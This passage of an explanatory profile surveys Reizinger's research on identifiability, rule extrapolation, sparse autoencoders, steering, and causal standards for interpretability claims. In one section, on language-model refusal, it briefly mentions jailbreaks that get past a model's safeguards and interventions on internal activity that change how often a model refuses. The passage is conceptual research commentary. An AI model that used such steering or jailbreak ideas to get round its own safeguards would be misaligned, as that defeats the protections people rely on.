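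They recommend that theorists check their assumed data generating processes against real data, and that practitioners stop judging representations by ImageNet classification alone. A representation that preserves an object's orientation scores no higher on a task that doesn't need orientation. This partly defends AnInfoNCE, whose representations kept more information but did worse at classification.

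The main opposing view is that progress comes from more data and computing power, and that theory lags behind. Reizinger and colleagues reply that more data can improve performance on unfamiliar tests simply by making those tests familiar, which leaves the problem of generalisation unsolved. This is a reasonable point about interpreting benchmarks, but it doesn't show that identifiability theory would produce better methods.

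### Equal loss, different behaviour

Language models also train with cross-entropy, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the preceding ones. In *Position*, an ICML 2024 paper, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues argued that a low loss on new text doesn't explain some of the most useful things large language models do. The loss is an average weighted by how often each piece of text occurs, so a model's response to a prompt that never occurs doesn't affect the loss.

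Their example is a formal language, a set of strings defined by exact rules. It contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Two rules define it. Each string has as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. The prompt bbaab breaks the rule about order, but a model can satisfy the rule about numbers by adding one a, which gives bbaaba, with three of each letter. Another model might stop at once. Both can have a perfect test loss, because no string in the language begins with bbaab. Keeping to one rule after a prompt has broken the other is called rule extrapolation.

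The team trained small Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, on this language. The models kept the numbers equal after 43.7% of rule-breaking prompts, averaged over 20 runs. The team then trained two more versions, one with additional helpful examples of such prompts and the other with misleading ones. All three versions reached the same minimal test loss, but their rates of rule extrapolation differed widely. The loss therefore can't explain the 43.7%, which Reizinger and colleagues attribute to inductive biases.

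The paper also covers prompts that are rare rather than impossible, which is the usual case in practice. Here it deals with in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. For one idealised type of training text, the team proved that a model can lack this ability even when its predictions are arbitrarily close to the ideal predictor's, as measured by KL divergence. In their construction, the predictions are changed only after certain long prompts, which are so rare that the change barely affects the average divergence. Even models that compute exactly the same function can have different weights, and further training on the same new data may then improve one much faster than the other.

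### Which architectures extrapolate rules?

*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) extended the experiment to six formal languages and several architectures. A Transformer can access all earlier tokens directly. The older LSTM processes one token at a time and updates a memory. xLSTM is a recent extension of the LSTM, and Mamba also carries a running state forward. The table shows how often each architecture followed the remaining rule after a prompt had broken the other.

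| Language | Rule still possible | Chance | Transformer | LSTM | Mamba | xLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with b | Even number of a's | 50% | 45% | 86% | 59% | 68% |
| b's, then a's | Even number of a's | 50% | 7% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| a's, then b's | Equal numbers | 15% | 66% | 38% | 30% | 44% |
| Nested brackets | Square brackets pair up and nest | 13% | 98% | 54% | 64% | 69% |
| a's, then b's, then c's | Equal numbers | 0.3% | 19% | 7% | 10% | 12% |
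| Brackets in any order | Square brackets pair up | 13% | 98% | 100% | 68% | 77% |

The Transformer was best or nearly best on the last four languages and worst on the two that require telling odd from even, a known weakness of the architecture. It often broke the even-number rule on ordinary prompts too, so those failures aren't specific to extrapolation. In the language of a's followed by b's, the LSTM, Mamba and xLSTM each had an average test loss of 0.019. The Transformer extrapolated best despite a slightly higher loss of 0.022.

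The ranking is less certain than the table suggests. The figures are the best values reached during training, averaged over five runs that sometimes varied a lot. They were also obtained by always choosing the most probable next token. When the team instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the LSTM did best overall.

A preference for simple rules might explain why extrapolation happens. While learning the language of a's and b's, the Transformer first favoured strings in the right order, and only later those that also had equal numbers of each letter. Mészáros and colleagues describe an ideal predictor that uses every explanation consistent with the training data and gives shorter ones exponentially more weight. No computer can run it exactly, and it is only a conjecture that models approximating it would extrapolate rules better.

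### Unfamiliar chess positions

Chess offers a richer test because a program can check whether any move is legal. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a Transformer with 270 million parameters to copy the moves that Stockfish, a leading chess engine, chose in about 525 million positions. They first removed positions with features that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as three white queens. The model received only the current board and could output illegal moves.

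The chess model's moves were all legal on familiar test positions. On boards with too many pieces of one kind, 97.2% were legal, and on shuffled starting positions from the variant Chess960, 96.5% were. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, the model retained the rules much better than the strategy, with 90.2% of its moves legal but only 2% matching Stockfish's preferred move.

Whole games showed a similar pattern. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the model came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. The drop was smaller on the website Lichess, where most opponents probably rely on remembered openings too. There the model was better than 48.5% of players in standard chess and 42.9% in Chess960. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, the model made legal moves 96% of the time but came last in its tournament, with 107 wins in 500 games.

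These results show that a Transformer can apply rules well outside its training data, but not that the training loss guarantees this, since the team didn't compare models with equal loss. Chess may also be a favourable case, because a knight moves the same way however many other knights are on the board.

### Why the results are compatible

The cross-entropy theorem applies to images that the assumed process can produce. The clusters in that process give every region of the sphere some probability, so the loss constrains the encoder everywhere on it. The language of a's and b's gives most strings zero probability, so the loss doesn't constrain how the model completes them. The loss also doesn't constrain a classifier on images that the assumed process never produces. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour on such unfamiliar inputs, and the language-model results don't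 contradict it.

The result on rare prompts is a bigger problem for applying the theorem, because real training only gets close to the minimum. Nelson and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Nielsen and co-authors that two models' next-token predictions can be close in KL divergence without the models having similar representations in their penultimate layers. A nearly perfect loss therefore does not show that a network has recovered the latent variables, even when the data fit the assumptions. The drop in R² to 65.5% with tight clusters may be an example.

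## What does he think interpretability research must show?

In papers on interpretability, Reizinger and his co-authors argue that researchers who find a readable pattern inside a network should also show two things. Their evidence should rule out rival explanations, and changing the pattern should change the model's behaviour in the way they claim.

This work builds on the cross-entropy theorem, which states that, under its assumptions, a classifier's representation is a linear map of the latent variables. A linear map can still mix those variables thoroughly. One entry of the representation may respond to elephants, balls and the colour pink, so an observer learns little by reading the entries one by one.

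### From overlapping concepts to sparse codes

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025), on which Reizinger is third of five authors, proposes a route from such mixtures to readable concepts. The route starts from linear representations, uses sparse coding to separate the concepts, and then measures whether the results make sense to people.

The paper illustrates linearity by adding a vision network's representations of an elephant and a pink ball, which gives something close to its representation of a picture containing both. Across ten examples, the match was significantly better than a baseline, while adding the raw pixels gave no such match. Ten examples are few, and simple addition can't fully explain the network's representations, because a blue triangle with a red square would give the same sum as a blue square with a red triangle, so the sum doesn't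 record which colour belongs to which shape.

Superposition arises when a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles. Suppose three concepts are represented in a plane by arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is present, the direction of its arrow identifies it, but if all three are equally present, the arrows cancel and the representation is the same as if none were there. Recovering the concepts therefore depends on only a few being present at once.

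Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, makes this precise. If there are N possible concepts and at most K are active at a time, a representation with M dimensions allows recovery with high probability when

M > O(K log(N/K)),

where O hides a constant factor. For a million concepts with 100 active, K log(N/K) is 100 × ln(10,000), or about 920 dimensions with the constant left out. Ten times as many possible concepts would raise this only to about 1,150, but ten times as many active ones would raise it to about 6,900.

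The formula assumes the concepts' directions are known, but in a real network they aren't. Sparse coding has to learn them together with the codes. For each representation y, it looks for a code z that makes ‖y − Θz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ small, where the columns of Θ are the current guesses at the directions. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises active entries. The method then adjusts Θ and repeats.

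This search is slow on large datasets. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces it with a small network that computes the code in one step, by applying a linear map and setting negative results to zero. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof by O'Neill and others that this simple encoder falls short of the optimal recovery that compressed sensing allows. They suggest this may be why SAEs don't always find the same features in different models. More expressive encoders recovered the codes better.

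Nobody knows the true concepts in a real network, so the last step needs a substitute for comparing against them. One option is the word intrusion task, in which people look for the outsider in a list such as "one, two, three, elephant". If they can find it reliably, the feature behind the other words probably has a clear meaning. In a 2012 study of word representations by Murphy and others, a sparse method raised accuracy on such a task from 46% to 92%. But the answer can depend on context. In "apple, orange, android", the outsider is android if the theme is fruit and orange if it is operating systems.

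The biggest gap is between linearity and sparse coding. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-entropy theorem assumes the representation has as many dimensions as there are latent variables, whereas in superposition it has fewer. This matters because the derivation requires the network to match the true probability of every class, which a network with too few dimensions can't do under the assumed process. The theorem also places the latent variables on a sphere, where typically none is zero, while sparse coding requires most to be zero. So the theorem doesn't yet supply the linear representation that the rest of the route requires.

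### Steering one concept and moving others

A feature that tracks a single concept may also control others. Mueller, Lee and colleagues tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), using concepts they knew in advance. Aaron Mueller is the first author and Reizinger the last. The project began at a causality workshop in February 2025, several months before Reizinger's visit to Mila.

The team used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). To control correlations, they chose a pair of values, such as positive sentiment and science, and made sentences containing both more frequent in the training data. They applied several methods to the representations of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, without changing the models.

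Linear probes, simple classifiers trained with the labels, were the supervised comparison. The SAEs, trained without labels, came in several designs. ReLU SAEs are the basic kind, Top-K SAEs keep only the largest entries, and SpADE relies on weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged. Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) are trained on the differences between the representations of two sentences and are provably identifiable under suitable conditions.

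Probes identified the concepts best until the correlation reached about 0.9. SSAEs were generally the best of the unsupervised methods, and their scores stayed steady even when the two values always occurred together. Most SAE features were sensitive to only one concept, although each concept was spread over many features. A classifier generally needed about ten features to reach full accuracy. The team therefore expected that changing a feature would affect only its own concept.

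They tested this by steering the model. For each concept value, they found the feature that correlated with it most strongly, set that feature to five times its highest training value, and ran the rest of the model. They then used probes on the final layer to measure how much the evidence for every concept had changed. Steering usually strengthened the intended concept but also shifted many unrelated ones.

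The team's selectivity score divides the effect on the intended value by the total effect on the values of the other concepts. The table shows the average scores for weak (0.1) and strong (0.9) correlation in the training data.

| Method | Pythia, 0.1 | Pythia, 0.9 | Gemma, 0.1 | Gemma, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K SAE | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

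With eight other values, a feature that moved everything equally would score 0.125. A score of 0.25 would mean the average side effect was half the intended effect. Some features scored much higher, up to 1.29, so selective control was possible for some concepts.

Interactions between features don't explain the side effects. When the team steered two features together, the result was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00. Two features can therefore act without interfering with each other and still both change the same unrelated concept. Mueller and colleagues conclude that researchers have to intervene and watch the output to establish that two mechanisms are independent, because showing that they occupy separate parts of a network isn't enough.

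The features may have steered badly partly because the main experiment chose them for detecting concepts. Dana Arad, Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov had found earlier that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly not the ones that control it in the output. Setting a feature to five times its maximum may also produce side effects that a gentler intervention wouldn't. The sentences came from a narrow artificial grammar with only four concepts, so the experiment shows that clean-looking features can steer badly, but not how often they do in ordinary use.

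### Matching claims to evidence

A gap between detecting a concept and controlling it is an example of a more general problem. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which separates association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence for one level doesn't automatically support claims about the next. The paper's running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. Shruti Joshi is first author, and Reizinger and Dhanya Sridhar advised the work equally.

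An association study might find that activity in some layer predicts whether the model will refuse. This supports the claim that an observer can decode refusal from that layer. It doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might influence both that activity and the model's answer.

In an intervention study, researchers replace the layer's activity with other values and check whether the model refuses more or less often. If it does, changing this layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that the layer is the only refusal mechanism, since other parts of the network may be able to produce the same behaviour. It also doesn't show that the intervention will work against a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the model's safeguards.

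A counterfactual question concerns a particular case, such as what change in activity would have made the model refuse a jailbreak that succeeded. An answer supports a claim about that one run of the model. Extending that claim to other prompts requires a structural model, which specifies how the parts affect one another and what stays fixed.

Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems a little pessimistic for neural networks, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one internal value changed, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The paper leaves open when such an experiment gives the true counterfactual answer.

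The team also checked the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers. About half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed, depending on how one interprets the verbs. For example, the team treated "encodes" as a word that can imply a counterfactual claim, though many researchers probably use it more loosely. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the field's young terminology and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

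Choosing the right kind of experiment doesn't guarantee a unique answer. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of those data can separate them without further assumptions. Similarly, several sets of sparse features may reconstruct the same representations about equally well, so an SAE's low training loss doesn't show which set, if any, matches the concepts a researcher has in mind.

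### Does a method that works need a guarantee?

The main opposing view is pragmatic. Neel Nanda and others argued in 2025 that researchers should choose measurable tasks that stand in for their final goal and judge methods by success on those tasks. A good deal of evidence supports this view. Without proofs of identifiability, researchers have induced refusals by steering, predicted sentiment with probes, and helped grandmasters improve with chess concepts extracted from a network.

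Joshi and colleagues accept these successes but reply that nothing guarantees they will carry over to new conditions. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that fail when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on data unlike their training data. Success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would solve that task but fail at the real goal. An identifiability theorem states the assumptions to check, such as whether two concepts vary separately, which helps predict where a method will fail.

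This is a good argument for testing methods under changed conditions, which a pragmatist can do without any theorem. The paper concedes that extensive robustness testing is a partial answer, and that its framework has yet to predict failures. The steering results also complicate the reply. Ordinary Top-K SAEs lack the identifiability guarantee that SSAEs have, yet their features were more selective on average in all four settings. A guarantee about recovering concepts from a representation doesn't ensure that changing a feature will affect the output cleanly.

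How strong a guarantee is needed may also depend on the task. The paper suggests that a yes-or-no classifier needs the latent variables identified only up to a linear map with a possible shift. Steering may need only a group of dimensions belonging to one concept, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires separate elements. The paper offers these as proposals for research and doesn't test them.

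### When a high score is misleading

Identifiability research also has measurement problems. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026), on which Reizinger is last author, examines the scores researchers use to show they have recovered latent variables. The most important is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each true latent variable with an entry of the representation and averages the strengths of their correlations. A score of 1 is supposed to mean that the representation has separated the variables, up to order and scale.

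The MCC can fail when latent variables are correlated. Suppose an encoder outputs 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ have equal variance. Because it mixes the variables, it should score well below 1. If the variables are uncorrelated, the MCC is 0.89. If their correlation is 0.9, the same encoder scores 0.99, because a mixture of two nearly identical variables closely resembles each one.

The paper proves that the MCC of linearly mixed representations approaches 1 as the correlation becomes extreme. In its experiments, such representations scored as high as 0.97. A representation that has failed to separate the variables can therefore score almost as well as one that has succeeded.

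The MCC also gave a perfect score to an encoder that kept only one of ten variables, because it counted only the matched pair. Pure noise scored 0.83 in a test with half as many dimensions as samples, because with few samples and many entries to choose from, some entry will correlate with each variable by chance. The paper's approximate formula for the noise score is √(2 log m / n), with m dimensions and n samples. For 4,096 dimensions, increasing the samples from 100 to 1,000 lowers the score from about 0.41 to 0.13.

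A reported MCC is hard to interpret without the correlations among the true variables, the number of samples and the score of a random encoder on the same data. Correlation is less of a concern on standard benchmarks that draw each latent variable independently. It matters more in causal representation learning, where latent variables influence one another and so are usually correlated. Mueller and colleagues also used the MCC, but they included an untrained SAE for comparison and didn't rely on the score to show that steering worked.

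R², the score in the cross-entropy experiments, holds up better. In the tests of linearly mixed representations, neither correlated latent variables nor pure noise inflated it. The cross-entropy theorem guarantees recovery only up to a linear map, so R² fits the claim even though it doesn't show whether a representation keeps the variables separate. Joshi and colleagues built their encoders by hand to isolate each metric's faults, and it is still unknown how often trained networks produce the same errors.

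### His own statements and AI risk

Reizinger stated these positions on interpretability jointly with others, and his statements in his own name are more general. On his website, he says his main motivation is to understand how and why deep learning models work. He also wants to ground machine learning in the physical world through causal principles and existing human knowledge, and he believes AI "can fundamentally transform how we do science".

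*Skills, Benchmarks, and Verification Are What AI-Assisted Research Needs* appeared at P-AGI's *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop*. The organisers asked participants to set aside whether artificial general intelligence will arrive and consider what research would stay relevant if it did, so his taking part doesn't show whether or when he expects it.

Reizinger has made no known public statement on catastrophic AI risk or AI governance, and his website and his profiles at Mila and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems contain none. The closest he comes is in the jointly signed *Causality is Key*, where Joshi and colleagues argue that anyone deploying a model in a safety-critical setting has to ask why a method works and when it will stop working. They are calling for better evidence, which doesn't show how dangerous Reizinger thinks AI is or how he thinks governments should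 regulate it.
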